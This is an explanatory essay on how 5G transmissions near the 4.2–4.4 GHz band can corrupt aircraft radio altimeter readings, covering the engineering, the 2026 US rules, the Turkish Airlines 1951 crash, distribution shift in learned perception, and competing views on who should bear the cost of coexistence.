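# When Outside Actors Change the Conditions That Automated Perception Relies On: Aircraft Altimeters, 5G and Similar Conflicts

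## How an outside change can make a working sensor wrong

A radio altimeter, or radar altimeter, measures an aircraft's height above the ground by timing a radio signal on its way down and back. Altimeters worldwide use the band from 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz (GHz), and for decades the band just below it carried mostly faint satellite signals. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial radio use in the United States, opened part of that lower band to mobile networks, and carriers later installed 5G base stations that transmit at high power. The altimeters had the same circuits and were as accurate as before on a test bench, but near some base stations their readings were no longer certain to be reliable. The FCC and the US aviation regulator did not issue a matched pair of rules meant to resolve the problem until July 2026.

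A mechanic would have found no broken part. The change came from an outside actor, meaning a person or organisation that neither makes nor runs an automated system but changes the conditions it works in. The carriers were licensed to transmit and were not jamming anything.

### How a sweeping altimeter finds height

Two altimeter designs share the band, according to *Operational and technical characteristics and protection criteria of radio altimeters* (2014), a reference document from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio and telecoms. A pulsed altimeter sends a short burst and times the echo. A frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) altimeter transmits continuously, and its signal repeatedly rises and falls in frequency at a steady rate. The echo returns from the ground at the frequency at which it was sent, but by then the transmitter's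 frequency has changed. A circuit in the receiver, the mixer, produces the difference between the two, a much lower "beat" frequency that increases with the distance to the ground.

The arithmetic is short. From height $h$ the signal travels a distance of $2h$, which takes $2h/c$ seconds, where $c$ is the speed of light. If the transmitter sweeps across a width $B$ in a time $T$, its frequency moves by $B/T$ hertz every second. Multiplying the two gives the beat frequency:

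$$f_b = \frac{2hB}{cT}$$

Suppose the altimeter sweeps 150 megahertz (MHz) in 10 milliseconds and the aircraft is at 100 feet, or 30.5 metres. The round trip takes about 203 nanoseconds. In that time the transmitter's frequency changes by about 3,050 hertz, which is the beat frequency. Each extra metre of height adds 100 hertz. These values are illustrative but ordinary. For example, one digital unit in the ITU's tables sweeps 150 MHz and repeats its pattern 143 times a second.

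A descending aircraft complicates this, because its motion shifts the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect). At a sink rate of 12 feet a second the shift is about 105 hertz, which in this example would make the height reading a metre too high or too low. The ITU gives 0.9 metres as the accuracy that automatic landing needs, so the error matters. Using both halves of the sweep removes it. Thornton, Sloop and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Convolutional Autoencoder for Interference Mitigation in FMCW Radar Altimeters*, write the beat on the rising half as $k\tau + f_D$ and on the falling half as $-k\tau + f_D$, where $k$ is the sweep rate $B/T$, $\tau$ the round-trip time and $f_D$ the Doppler shift. Subtracting one from the other cancels the Doppler term.

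Finally, the altimeter must pick out the ground in the beat signal. Some units count how often the signal crosses zero, which gives its dominant frequency. Newer ones use a Fourier transform to split the signal into its component frequencies, then apply the manufacturer's own rules to select the one that corresponds to the ground.

### What acts on the reading

Pilots hear the altimeter's height readings called out on approach, but much of its output goes directly to other systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) listed many of these systems when it proposed new altimeter standards that January.

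| System | What it does with the height | What a wrong height can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Autoland and low-visibility guidance | Times the flare (raising the nose just before touchdown) and the cut in power | An unexpected manoeuvre close to the ground |
| Autothrottle | Reduces power for landing | If the reading is too low, an early loss of speed and a landing short of the runway |
| Thrust reversers and ground spoilers, on some aircraft | Confirms that the aircraft is on the ground before they deploy | If the reading is too high, a longer stopping distance |
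| Terrain warning | Triggers an alarm, between 30 and 2,500 feet, when the aircraft is too low or closing on the ground too fast | A false alarm, or none |
| Collision avoidance | Needs the height below 2,350 feet | No warning of another aircraft |
| Wind-shear alerting | Detects an unexpected change in height | Too little thrust to escape |
| Helicopter hover and search-and-rescue modes | Hold the aircraft at a set height | An unexpected manoeuvre at low altitude |

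Some aircraft also have tail-strike protection, which pushes the nose down when the altimeter indicates that the tail is about to hit the runway.

A wrong height that the system presents as valid is more dangerous than a missing one, because the crew knows when the height is missing. According to the ITU, a missing height disables the autopilot on approach, and the crew must land by hand or go elsewhere. In comments on the FAA's proposal, the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union, gave an example of a wrong reading that was unrelated to 5G. Turkish Airlines flight 1951 crashed near Amsterdam in 2009 after a faulty altimeter set off hazardous behaviour in the automation. An autothrottle cannot distinguish a wrong height caused by a broken altimeter from one caused by a base station. The union worried that a malfunction can begin well above 500 feet and become apparent only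 lower down, when little time remains to recover.

### Two ways in

Radio engineers compare two powers in decibels (dB), calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of their ratio. A difference of 10 dB therefore means ten times the power, 20 dB a hundred times and 3 dB about double. Power in dBm is measured relative to one milliwatt. According to the FAA, an altimeter has to isolate echoes as weak as −120 dBm, or a millionth of a billionth of a watt.

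Signals in the neighbouring band became much stronger. Satellite signals had reached the ground at no more than about −99 dBm per megahertz, whereas a base station in the new band may transmit up to 65 dBm (about three kilowatts) per megahertz. The FAA cautions that the two limits apply differently, and the 164 dB gap does overstate the contrast, because the satellite figure is for received power and the base station figure is for transmitted power. *A Comparative Systems-Engineering Framework for RFI Coexistence in Radio Astronomy* (Dlamini, 2026) gives the standard formula for loss in open space, which allows a rough correction. At 3.9 GHz, a signal weakens by about 104 dB over a kilometre. An aircraft one kilometre away, in the full strength of the beam, would therefore still receive around −39 dBm per megahertz, which is about 60 dB, or a million times, above the satellite figure. Most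 aircraft will receive a good deal less, because base stations normally aim at or below the horizon.

Such a transmission can disrupt an altimeter in two ways. *Compatibility between mobile or fixed communications networks (MFCN) operating in 3400-3800 MHz* (2024), a study by the Electronic Communications Committee (ECC) of Europe's spectrum authorities, treats them separately as "blocking" and "unwanted emissions".

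Blocking occurs when a signal in an adjacent band is strong enough to overload the altimeter's receiver, even though the base station keeps to its own frequencies. The overloaded circuits distort everything that passes through them, including the echo. The remedy on the aircraft is a better filter, which passes the altimeters' band of 4.2 to 4.4 GHz and weakens signals outside it. Altimeters already had filters, but these cut off gradually. The ITU models them as removing 24 dB per octave, an octave being a halving or doubling of frequency. The Lower C-band, which the FCC opened in 2020, runs from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz. Its upper edge is less than a tenth of an octave below the altimeters' band, so the filter removes slightly under 2 dB there, or about a third of the power. Even at 3.7 GHz, more than a third of the power still gets through.

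The US and European avionics standards bodies, RTCA and EUROCAE, published their altimeter standards in 1974 and 1980. The standards made no provision for powerful transmissions on nearby frequencies because there were none at the time. Adding a sharper filter takes less engineering than developing a new altimeter. In *Radar Altimeter Redesign for Multi-Stage Interference Risk Mitigation in 5G and Beyond*, Rock and Wang (2023) work through the certification of a filter placed ahead of an existing altimeter's receiver input and class it as a minor hardware change.

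The other way a base station can interfere with an altimeter is through spurious emissions, the weak power that every transmitter leaks into frequencies outside its own. Some of this power falls between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz, the altimeter's own band, where a filter that blocked it would also block the echo. Rock and Wang also expect the filter to keep out spurious emissions, but it can't do so within this band.

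The effect of interference inside the band depends on how widely it is spread across frequencies. Interference spread across many megahertz raises the background noise until the receiver can no longer detect the echo. If the interference is a signal at one fixed frequency, the altimeter's sweep passes that frequency, and the difference between the two briefly falls into the range where the receiver looks for beats. For the digital unit with the 150 MHz sweep, this happens about 0.4% of the time, according to the ITU's formula. If the signal is strong enough, its components can register as valid heights, and the ITU says the altimeter will then have no way to exclude them from its calculation.

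The FAA's July 2026 rule, *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems*, quantifies the difference between the two routes. Its interference tolerance mask is a table of how much interference an altimeter must withstand in each frequency range. At 4.1 GHz the required tolerance is 9.5 dB above one watt per square metre per megahertz. Inside the altimeters' band it is 82 dB below that reference. The FAA describes these values as the best rejection that current technology can achieve without harming the instrument's performance, so a state-of-the-art altimeter can withstand more than a billion times as much interference at 4.1 GHz as inside its own band.

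This is why the dispute cannot end with one side making all the changes. To reduce interference from a signal in an adjacent band, the airline can fit a better altimeter, or the carrier can turn down the power, move the mast or tilt the beam. Any of these helps, so the choice among them is an open question of cost and fairness. There is less choice with unwanted emissions that fall inside the altimeters' own band. Many commenters on the FAA's proposal pointed out that altimeters cannot filter these out, so airlines cannot solve the problem by buying better ones. Gulfstream, the business-jet maker, wanted filters on the base stations. According to the FAA, the FCC's companion rule lowers the limit on what a Lower C-band transmitter may emit into the altimeters' band from −13 to −46 dBm per megahertz, measured at the transmitter's output, which is a two-thousandfold reduction.

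### When the same reading stops meaning the same height

The altimeter's trouble has a general form. Write the reading as

$$r = g(h, e) + \text{noise}$$

where $h$ is the true height and $e$ stands for surroundings that other people control, here mainly the strength and frequency of nearby transmissions. The function $g$ is the instrument itself. Engineers test it with the surroundings at some familiar value $e_0$, and everything downstream depends on what they found there, namely that a reading of 100 feet means a height of about 100 feet.

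Distribution shift is a difference between the data behind a system's design or training and the data that reach it in use. In symbols, the joint probability $P(r, h)$ of readings and heights is no longer what it was. That probability splits into two factors:

$$P(r, h) = P(r)\,P(h \mid r)$$

Sometimes only the first factor changes. If an airline adds a route to a hilly region, low readings become more common over the terrain on approach, but a reading of 100 feet still indicates a height of 100 feet. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and a sound instrument stays accurate under it. A change in $e$ is more serious because it can alter the second factor, the probability of a height given a reading.

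In a toy example with invented numbers, an aircraft is at 1,000 feet for 99 of every 100 readings and at 100 feet for the other one. In the old surroundings the altimeter is always right, so every reading of 100 feet is true. Interference then turns 1% of the readings taken at 1,000 feet into readings of 100 feet. Out of 10,000 readings, 100 are now true readings of 100 feet and 99 are false ones taken at 1,000 feet. The altimeter is still right 99% of the time overall, but a reading of 100 feet is true only about half the time. The function $g$ has not changed, so the altimeter would still score perfectly on the test bench, where $e$ is still $e_0$.

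An altimeter's reading in feet summarizes a radio signal that contains much more information. Two situations that produce the same reading may look quite different in the raw signal, and if they do, better processing could in principle recover the correct height. But if interference has saturated the receiver or made the echo unrecoverable, recalibrating the output cannot restore the lost information. A filter has to remove the interference before that happens.

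Engineers can also express a radio receiver's surroundings as a measurable quantity. Dlamini defines a coexistence margin as the interference a receiver can tolerate minus the interference it receives, both in decibels. The altimeter's maker sets the tolerance, while the interference received depends largely on neighbouring transmitters and their distance. According to Dlamini, the old filters were adequate for the conditions their designers expected, but became inadequate when the power of neighbouring transmissions rose by many orders of magnitude.

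An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions its designers built it to work in, such as certain roads, in certain weather, up to a certain speed. The usual worry is that the vehicle will leave its domain, for instance by driving into snow. With the altimeters, other people changed the conditions while aircraft kept flying the same approaches to the same airports. The old standards didn't cover strong signals on nearby frequencies, so there was no stated limit that anyone could notice they were crossing. The new mask fills that gap. The FAA says it in effect defines an interference environment in which the altimeter works, which is one part of a design domain. But the FAA regulates aircraft and not the airwaves, so it can set the limit but can't make the users of nearby frequencies comply with it.

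### What this can teach about learned perception

Radio altimeters use fixed rules and are not trained on examples. Their errors under interference result from those rules and from their filters and amplifiers. We therefore cannot use evidence of how often 5G disturbs them to estimate how often a camera system with a neural network will misread an altered road.

The formal account does carry over to learned systems, since it made no assumption about where $g$ comes from. A learned system's output also depends on both the true state of the world and surroundings that others control. The system can pass every test drawn from the old surroundings even though its outputs no longer reliably indicate the true state in the new ones. In any such case, one can ask whether the party with the sensor can fix the problem at all, as the altimeter engineers had to.

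Engineers can calculate how much interference an altimeter will tolerate because they know the filter's slope and can measure the power at which the receiver overloads. The FAA could set out the required tolerance in a table of fewer than twenty rows. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent table for a neural network, specifying how much new road paint or unfamiliar street lighting it must tolerate. Unlike an old altimeter, a learned system can be retrained, but this requires examples from the new surroundings, and few or none exist when the change happens.

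In an experiment that falls between the two cases, Thornton and colleagues at Virginia Tech and Boeing trained a neural network to clean the raw radio signal before an otherwise conventional altimeter processes it. The training set held 50,000 simulated signals contaminated with steady tones, short data bursts and 5G waveforms, all inside the altimeters' own band. Under severe interference, the network cut the error in height by more than 85% compared with a standard adaptive filter. It also handled over-the-air signals on laboratory radio hardware, though without a moving aircraft and so without Doppler shifts. These results qualify the claim that an altimeter cannot cope with interference in its own band, because processing that exploits the structure of the interference may work where a filter does not. The network may not do as well against the unstructured emissions that spill into the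 band from a real base station.

The network is also vulnerable to outside changes because it depends on what it learned in training. Thornton and colleagues say that the training data must be diverse and representative of changing real-world conditions, and that such networks are hard to interpret, which is a drawback in aviation. If an altimeter relied on one, its training set would partly determine the conditions it was designed to handle. A new user of neighbouring spectrum, with a waveform absent from those 50,000 signals, could shift the input distribution again.

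There are roughly three views on who should prevent or detect such a change. The first is that whoever changes the surroundings must protect the sensors already in use before making the change. The second is that a sensor must tolerate lawful activity nearby, so its makers and owners should expect the surroundings to change and build for it. The third is that the operator of the automated system must watch for changes and stop relying on the sensor when conditions move outside those it was designed for.

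## The view that the newcomer must protect sensors already in use

Pilots' unions, airlines, and aircraft and avionics makers broadly hold that anyone who wants to transmit near the altimeters' band should first show that this is harmless. Joseph DePete, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, argued this to Congress in February 2022, two weeks into the 5G rollout in the Lower C-band. In *Testimony of Captain Joseph G. DePete* (2022), he called it "an affront to airline pilots" that the FCC had sold the spectrum without heeding their concerns, and he wanted the FAA to have the power to reject spectrum applications that affect aviation "until safety can be ensured".

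### From an old approval to a duty on the newcomer

The argument begins with the tests regulators relied on to certify altimeters, which covered only the faint signals then present on neighbouring frequencies. When the 5G masts went up, the certificates remained formally valid, but the evidence behind them no longer covered the conditions in which aircraft flew.

The FAA has had to correct these approvals one place at a time. For example, an airworthiness directive (a binding order to correct an unsafe condition) that took effect in July 2026 prohibits certain operations that need altimeter data in Canadian airspace, because altimeters "cannot be relied upon" if they experience interference from Lower C-band networks there. The order applies to every transport and commuter aeroplane with a radio altimeter.

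This is hard to dispute as a point about evidence, but it doesn't yet settle who should do the new tests. A certificate describes an aircraft and does not bind the users of neighbouring frequencies. The ITU calls certifying an altimeter "a lengthy and costly process", so aircraft owners have an obvious interest in putting the burden on somebody else.

Aviation groups therefore also appeal to international law. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2026), a United Nations agency, cites two provisions of the Radio Regulations, the treaty on the use of radio frequencies. No. 5.438 reserves radionavigation in the 4.2–4.4 GHz band for aircraft altimeters and their associated ground equipment. In No. 4.10, governments recognise that safety services need "special measures to ensure their freedom from harmful interference", and that they must consider this when assigning frequencies.

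The reservation gives aviation strong grounds to complain about unwanted emissions, which fall inside the altimeters' own band. It helps much less against blocking, because a carrier whose signal stays below 3.98 GHz has not entered the reserved band, even if the signal overloads an altimeter's receiver. There, aviation has to rely on No. 4.10, which requires governments to take safety into account but sets no limit in decibels.

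The newcomer also controls when, where and how strongly it transmits, while an aircraft's crew cannot turn down a base station. When the wireless industry said that 5G worked in 40 other countries, DePete described what some of them had required. Japan's power limit was about 2% of the highest US limit, and Japan still kept transmitters away from flight paths. Canada prohibited 5G transmitters in zones around 26 airports and required antennas across the country to tilt down. In the Joint Aviation Community's *Upper C-band (3.98 to 4.2 GHz)* (2026), 22 aviation organisations and companies asked the FCC to write any limits needed to protect altimeters into its own rules, because the FAA cannot impose them on carriers.

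The newcomer also knows first where the next mast will stand and which way its antennas will point. By early 2022 the FAA had published 1,851 notices to pilots about 5G. The notices changed as the network grew, so a pilot had to reread the notice for an airport visited the day before. People in aviation knew the general plan early, and the union first wrote to the FCC about it in May 2018. The newcomer's advantage was knowing the details of each transmitter, which a safety analysis requires.

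Finally, the passengers never agreed to the risk. Many of them own 5G phones and benefit from the network, but they did not consent to a less reliable landing by buying a phone. They also cannot judge the risk, because they cannot know which altimeter is on board or which masts stand under the approach. The FAA reasons similarly when it refuses to trade safety at one location against safety at another. By that reasoning, a low average risk would not justify the risk to people flying over one badly placed mast.

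Together, these points make a better case than one based only on who came first, which would protect a poor receiver as firmly as a good one. The newcomer creates the risk and can limit it most easily, while the people exposed to it have neither information nor a choice. It is therefore reasonable to ask the newcomer to show first that its change is safe.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

How much protection a sensor deserves depends partly on what happens when its readings are wrong. In its 2026 comments to the FAA, the pilots' union cited a crash that shows these consequences step by step.

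On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport with 135 people on board. It was a training flight, with the first officer flying, the captain also acting as instructor, and a third pilot sitting behind them as an observer. The fullest account of the flight is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

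The aircraft had two radio altimeters. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left one and would switch to the right only if the left flagged its reading as faulty. The left altimeter had been giving wrong readings since shortly after take-off. During the approach it showed −8 feet without flagging a fault, so the autothrottle kept using it. A wrong reading that the system presents as valid is called a silent error.

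The autothrottle has a mode called "retard flare", which brings the engines back to idle in the last moments of a landing. The mode requires a radio height below 27 feet, flaps extended beyond 12.5 degrees, an active speed-control mode, and an aircraft that is neither holding a selected altitude nor moving to one. The false height satisfied the first condition. The other conditions were met when the crew selected a fixed rate of descent at 2,000 feet. The thrust levers moved to idle and the word "RETARD" appeared on both pilots' displays. Meanwhile the autopilot, which was getting the correct height from the right-hand altimeter, was steering to stay on the glide path, the ideal line of descent to the runway. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain lift.

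The crew noticed late, partly because idle engines looked normal. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up close to the runway without sending it lower, so it had to meet the glide path from above, losing both speed and height. The pilots knew that an altimeter was faulty. False landing-gear warnings had sounded on the way down, and the observer mentioned the failure just after the engines went to idle. But their manuals did not explain that a fault in the left altimeter could affect the autothrottle. They were also still working through the landing checklist, which they should have finished by 1,000 feet, and the observer was relaying messages to and from the cabin crew. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Board, classed the event as an "automation surprise" and examined the gaps in training and manuals behind it.

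At 750 feet the speed dropped below the 144 knots the crew had selected. The frame of the speed indicator began to flash at 126 knots. Nobody reacted until the control columns shook at 460 feet to warn of an approaching stall, the point at which the wings no longer give enough lift. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took over the controls, which probably interrupted the first officer's push, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds passed between the start of the warning and full thrust. By then the aircraft had stalled and was about 350 feet above the ground, too low to recover. It hit a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine people died, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured.

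The Board never found out why the altimeter showed −8 feet. 5G cannot have been the cause, because the crash happened eleven years before the FCC opened the Lower C-band to mobile networks. Turkish Airlines had been reporting altimeter trouble to Boeing since 2001 and suspected corrosion. In 2004 Boeing had reviewed two incidents in which negative readings triggered the same mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, and concluded that pilots had enough warning to step in.

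The FAA had argued that errors above 500 feet matter less because crews have more time to recover. The accident supports the union's objection, since the autothrottle reacted at 2,000 feet and the crew did not understand the danger until the aircraft was below 500 feet. The FAA still declined to set a separate requirement above 500 feet because the FCC has limited the new base stations to a height of 450 feet, so their signals weaken as an aircraft climbs.

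The crash is weaker evidence about who should prevent such errors, because no outside actor had changed anything. In its technical recommendations, the Board asked Boeing and the aviation regulators for more reliable altimeters and an autothrottle that responds better to wrong heights. A correct height was available on board the whole time, and comparing the two altimeters would have exposed the fault. Interference could be harder to catch that way. On this aircraft, the antennas of both altimeters sit in a row under the fuselage, so a strong signal from one mast would reach both.

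### Does being first create a permanent right?

Spectrum policy generally does not require a newcomer to protect sensors already in use. Satellite operators were using the Upper C-band (3.98 to 4.2 GHz) itself, which is a stronger position than using a neighboring band, yet the FCC is moving them into a small part of it in return for payments. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, cites an established FCC framework under which existing users who must modify their equipment because of a spectrum change can recover reasonable, documented costs. That framework does not let them veto the change.

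Most of the US aviation industry now argues on those terms. In reply comments in February 2026, the Joint Aviation Community accepted a "managed transition" in which owners would modify or replace about 58,500 altimeters on some 40,800 aircraft. ICAO is stricter and opposes any new mobile use of 4.4 to 4.8 GHz, just above the altimeters' band, that would reduce the altimeters' protection or impose "additional regulatory or technical constraints" on them. Read literally, this would rule out any new mobile use that made a retrofit compulsory, even if the retrofit were paid for.

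The US industry's demand for a "one and done" solution keeps part of the idea that sensors already in use have a permanent right to protection. Many operators had already refitted their altimeters for the Lower C-band, then learned that the new units would not cope with signals in the Upper C-band. Gulfstream asked for an assurance that this would be the last such change to the band. The FAA designed its new standard with further changes in mind, but it says it cannot guarantee compatibility with future services at 4.4 to 4.8 GHz. Governments will consider mobile use of those frequencies at a world radio conference in late 2027. ICAO says new altimeters will not be available worldwide until 2030 or later, and it wants the studies for that conference to cover the models now flying.

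### Can anyone show that a new signal is harmless?

In early 2022, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved particular combinations of aircraft and altimeter for particular airports, and sometimes only for particular runways. Each approval lasted 30 days. According to DePete, this largely prevented a breakdown in airline service, but pilots had to check which approval applied to their aircraft, and some aircraft might never qualify. Nobody could run such a system for long with tens of thousands of aircraft and a growing 5G network.

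Aviation groups reply that a newcomer need not test every combination of signal and altimeter. If regulators set the strongest permitted signal and the minimum interference tolerance for altimeters, engineers can analyse the worst case once. This works only if altimeter makers share their data. Carriers cannot measure the tolerance of every receiver in service, so a rule that puts the whole burden of proof on them would let existing users block a change by withholding information. The five manufacturers that supply nearly all altimeters in US aircraft gave the FAA performance data in early 2025, but ICAO says that little data exists for frequencies above 4.4 GHz.

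Calling a signal harmless also requires a numerical limit on risk. The Joint Aviation Community says that aviation "accepts almost no risk" and that regulators certify many critical systems to fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion flight hours. It argues that outsiders mistake this normal practice for excessive caution. US airlines operate about 27,000 flights a day. If each took two hours, they would need about 50 years to fly a billion hours, so experience alone cannot show that a signal meets the standard.

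That weakens an objection from one individual who commented on the FAA's proposal and doubted that new altimeters were necessary, because no systemic interference had occurred under the existing restrictions. A few years without systemic interference are reassuring, but during that time carriers were keeping to voluntary limits near airports and the FAA was restricting some landings. According to the FAA, the altimeters now installed could not withstand transmissions at the full power the FCC originally allowed.

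### Would the rule freeze change?

The Joint Aviation Community quotes the FAA's finding that opening even 20 MHz above the Lower C-band would require owners to modify or replace more than 45% of the altimeters already upgraded for 5G. If newcomers strictly had to protect sensors already in use, carriers could not interfere with those altimeters. Aircraft owners would then have little reason to replace them, and receivers built for earlier radio conditions would limit everyone else's use of the spectrum for decades.

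The aviation industry wants new transmissions delayed until a fixed date. It first estimated that airlines would finish refitting in 2032. A group of airlines and manufacturers later told the FCC that, with rebates, a late-2030 deadline could be met. Regulators largely adopted this timetable for the big carriers. New transmissions in the Upper C-band may begin on 31 December 2030, one day after those carriers' deadline. Most smaller operators have until October 2034, so for up to four years the newcomer may transmit while some aircraft still carry the old altimeters. The FAA may restrict how those aircraft fly, which puts part of the burden back on the existing user.

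### Sensors without a reserved band

The rule is much harder to apply to cameras, or to lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A regulator planning a new mobile band can look up who uses the neighboring frequencies, but a shop owner who installs a mirrored front or a bright animated sign has no register of the automated vehicles that pass. No treaty protects those vehicles' view of the street. The owner also could not prove the sign harmless, because neural networks have no equivalent of the altimeters' tolerance table.

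A rule that protects whoever came first also tends to favour other users of the street over automated vehicles. Roads, signs and shopfronts were there long before these vehicles, so for now the camera system is the newcomer, and its maker would have to show that the vehicle can cope with the street as other people use it. If a city came to depend on such vehicles, their operators could make the argument from reliance that airlines make today.

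The argument from knowledge and control applies better here. A road authority knows weeks ahead that it will repaint a junction or change its traffic lights, and it can publish the date and design at little cost. A duty to give this notice would be much less demanding than a duty to prove the change harmless. It would fall on the few bodies that alter streets on a large scale, and the vehicle's operator would still have to work out whether the system can handle the change.

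## The view that a sensor must tolerate its lawful neighbours

Wireless carriers and CTIA, their US trade association, point out that the carriers kept to their own band. A base station at 3.9 GHz transmits on frequencies its owner bought from the government. If it disturbs an altimeter without leaking anything into 4.2–4.4 GHz, the altimeter's receiver must be picking up energy from frequencies not assigned to aviation. Engineers call this listening out of band. The carriers argue that forcing them to reduce power gives the altimeter's owner a veto over spectrum that the owner neither holds nor paid for.

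CTIA was still making this argument in 2026. A footnote in the FCC's *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026), the order that opened the next block of spectrum to mobile networks, quotes CTIA's argument that the aviation industry "is not being relocated or otherwise deprived of their spectrum use rights".

Supporters of this view also complain that an airline has little reason to buy a sharper filter before a neighbour arrives, because the airline pays the whole cost while the benefit goes to whoever wants to use the band next door. Receivers therefore remain poor at rejecting signals from that band, and each new one makes the band harder to use.

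The carriers can cite the case of Ligado Networks, which wanted to run a ground network beside the GPS band. MITRE's *Receiver Interference Immunity* (2025), a study for the agency that manages the US government's own spectrum, gives the history. Over 17 years Ligado and its predecessors cut the proposed power of their base stations from 1,585 watts to 9.5 and gave up a block of frequencies close to GPS. The FCC approved the network in 2020, but federal agencies still objected. Ligado postponed even a trial of the network, and in 2023 it sued the government for as much as $39 billion. An independent review had found that most GPS receivers could tolerate the network, so a minority of receivers was a major reason the network did not operate. Some of the most sensitive receivers are built to pick up satellite corrections in the neighbouring band as well as GPS, so not all of that minority were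 badly made.

The FAA now uses similar reasoning to measure the benefits of its 2026 rule. It compares the rule with a scenario in which nobody has to fit better altimeters and the Upper C-band auction draws no bids. That assumption is extreme, but the FAA makes it because bidders learned after the 2020 auction that a licence does not guarantee a starting date.

### Why the FCC thought 220 MHz was enough

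When the FCC (2020) opened the Lower C-band, it kept 5G out of the 220 MHz between the top of that band and the bottom of the altimeters' band. This gap, called a guard band, was twice the minimum that Boeing and another aviation commenter had discussed in their first submissions.

Late in the process, the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), an aviation research group, submitted preliminary laboratory results. It simulated an aircraft at 200 feet, with many other altimeters operating nearby and 5G filling the band below. Height errors began at power levels from −51 to −21 dBm per megahertz, depending on the altimeter. The most tolerant model could therefore withstand about a thousand times as much power as the most sensitive.

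T-Mobile hired the engineering firm Alion to review AVSI's study. Alion objected that AVSI had found the interference levels at which altimeters fail without checking whether an aircraft would ever encounter them. Two altimeter types had failed because of interference from the other altimeters, and AVSI had to adjust the scenario. Alion also said that the simulated 5G signal leaked more power outside its band than FCC limits allow for almost any comparable service.

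The FCC sided with T-Mobile. It concluded that its limits on power and emissions, together with the frequency gap, gave altimeters "all due protection", and that "well-designed equipment should not ordinarily receive any significant interference". It still wanted further study of why there was any potential for interference, and it expected the aviation industry to take account of the changing radio environment and act if necessary. A year later, 5G Americas' *Mid Band Spectrum and the Co Existence with Radio Altimeters* (2021) relied on this finding and stressed that the FCC had considered aviation's comments before reaching it.

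Much of the reasoning depends on the words "well-designed". A gap in frequency helps only a receiver whose filter is steep enough to use it. Across the 220 MHz gap, an old altimeter filter of the kind the ITU describes weakens a signal by less than 2 dB. In the same order, the FCC expected satellite dishes to have filters that weaken signals by more than 60 dB across a gap of only 20 MHz. A dish on the ground can carry a bulkier filter than an aircraft can, but the comparison shows that altimeters in service were far from the equipment the FCC had in mind.

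The FCC also set a numerical limit on the power that carriers' signals may deliver to satellite dishes, which it did not do for altimeters. It began with −59 dBm, the total power that satellite operators said a dish's receiver could take without noticeable harm. The required filter removes about 64 dB, so the antenna may collect about +5 dBm, or roughly −19 dBm per megahertz across the 280 MHz of the new band. Converting this to power arriving per square metre gives the limit the FCC adopted, −16 decibels relative to one watt per square metre per megahertz. If a carrier stays under this limit and the dish's owner has not fitted the filter, the owner has to accept the interference.

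The tolerant-receiver view works under that arrangement because each side knows what it must do. The altimeter makers faced only a general expectation that they would take "appropriate action, if necessary", which is too vague for any engineer to build a filter to.

### What other countries allowed

Carriers also argued that aircraft were landing safely in about 40 countries where 5G was running in this part of the spectrum. Japan was their best example because carriers there transmit at up to 4.1 GHz, only 100 MHz below the altimeter band.

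The US Department of Transportation (DOT, 2021) replied by citing France, which had auctioned frequencies only up to 3.8 GHz, leaving a gap of 400 MHz below the altimeter band. The department argued that AVSI's tests had shown a gap of 220 MHz to be too small.

Both sides argued about the width of the gap between 5G and altimeter frequencies, but transmission power may have mattered more. In the ITU's model of an old altimeter's filter, a signal at 4.1 GHz gets through only about 1 dB stronger than one at 3.98 GHz. Japan's power limit was about 2% of the highest US limit, or 17 dB lower. At the same distance and full permitted power, a Japanese base station would therefore cause much less interference in an old altimeter than an American one, even though its signal is closer to the altimeter's frequencies. By the same model, France's wider gap reduced interference by less than 2 dB. Not all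 real altimeters follow the model, however, and AVSI found that tolerance began to drop as 5G filled the spectrum above 3.9 GHz.

The other conditions also differed, as DePete pointed out for Japan and Canada. In early 2022 the FAA published a comparison with France. US carriers' power was two and a half times the French level, even after they agreed to temporary reductions. France required antennas near airports to tilt downwards, and its buffer zones covered the last 96 seconds of a flight, compared with 20 seconds in the United States.

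The foreign record is good evidence that 5G and old altimeters can coexist at lower power and with some care around runways. It provides little evidence about operation at full US power. It is also an awkward precedent for the carriers, because the comparison was meant to show that restricting 5G was unnecessary, and these countries had restricted it.

### Coase on whose interference it is

The theory behind the carriers' position comes from the economist Ronald Coase. He argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that the government should define rights to use frequencies and let people buy and sell them. He generalised the argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960).

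Both papers discuss the 1879 English case *Sturges v. Bridgman*. A confectioner had pounded ingredients with heavy mortars for decades. A doctor moved in next door and later built a consulting room against the shared wall, where the noise made it hard to listen to patients' chests. The court ordered the confectioner to stop.

Coase argued that the problem is reciprocal, although we would normally say that the confectioner harmed the doctor. There was no conflict until the doctor began work that needed quiet beside a noisy wall, and sparing him meant harming the confectioner. The economic question is which of the two harms costs more to avoid.

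To illustrate the same reasoning with invented numbers, suppose that 200 aircraft use an airport, that a filter for each costs $20,000, and that the right to transmit nearby is worth $10 million to a carrier. Flying with unreliable altimeters would cost the owners more than any of the alternatives. Fitting filters to all the aircraft would cost $4 million, which is less than the $10 million lost by leaving the band unused.

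The aircraft will get filters whichever side the law favours, so the law decides only who pays for them. The carrier will pay if the law protects the altimeters, because it will still come out $6 million ahead, and the aircraft owners will pay if the law favours the carrier.

Now suppose that a filter is not enough and each aircraft needs a new altimeter at $60,000, or $12 million in all. The carrier won't transmit under either rule. If the law protects the altimeters, the carrier won't pay $12 million to use a band worth $10 million to it. If the law favours the carrier, the owners will pay it between $10 million and $12 million not to transmit.

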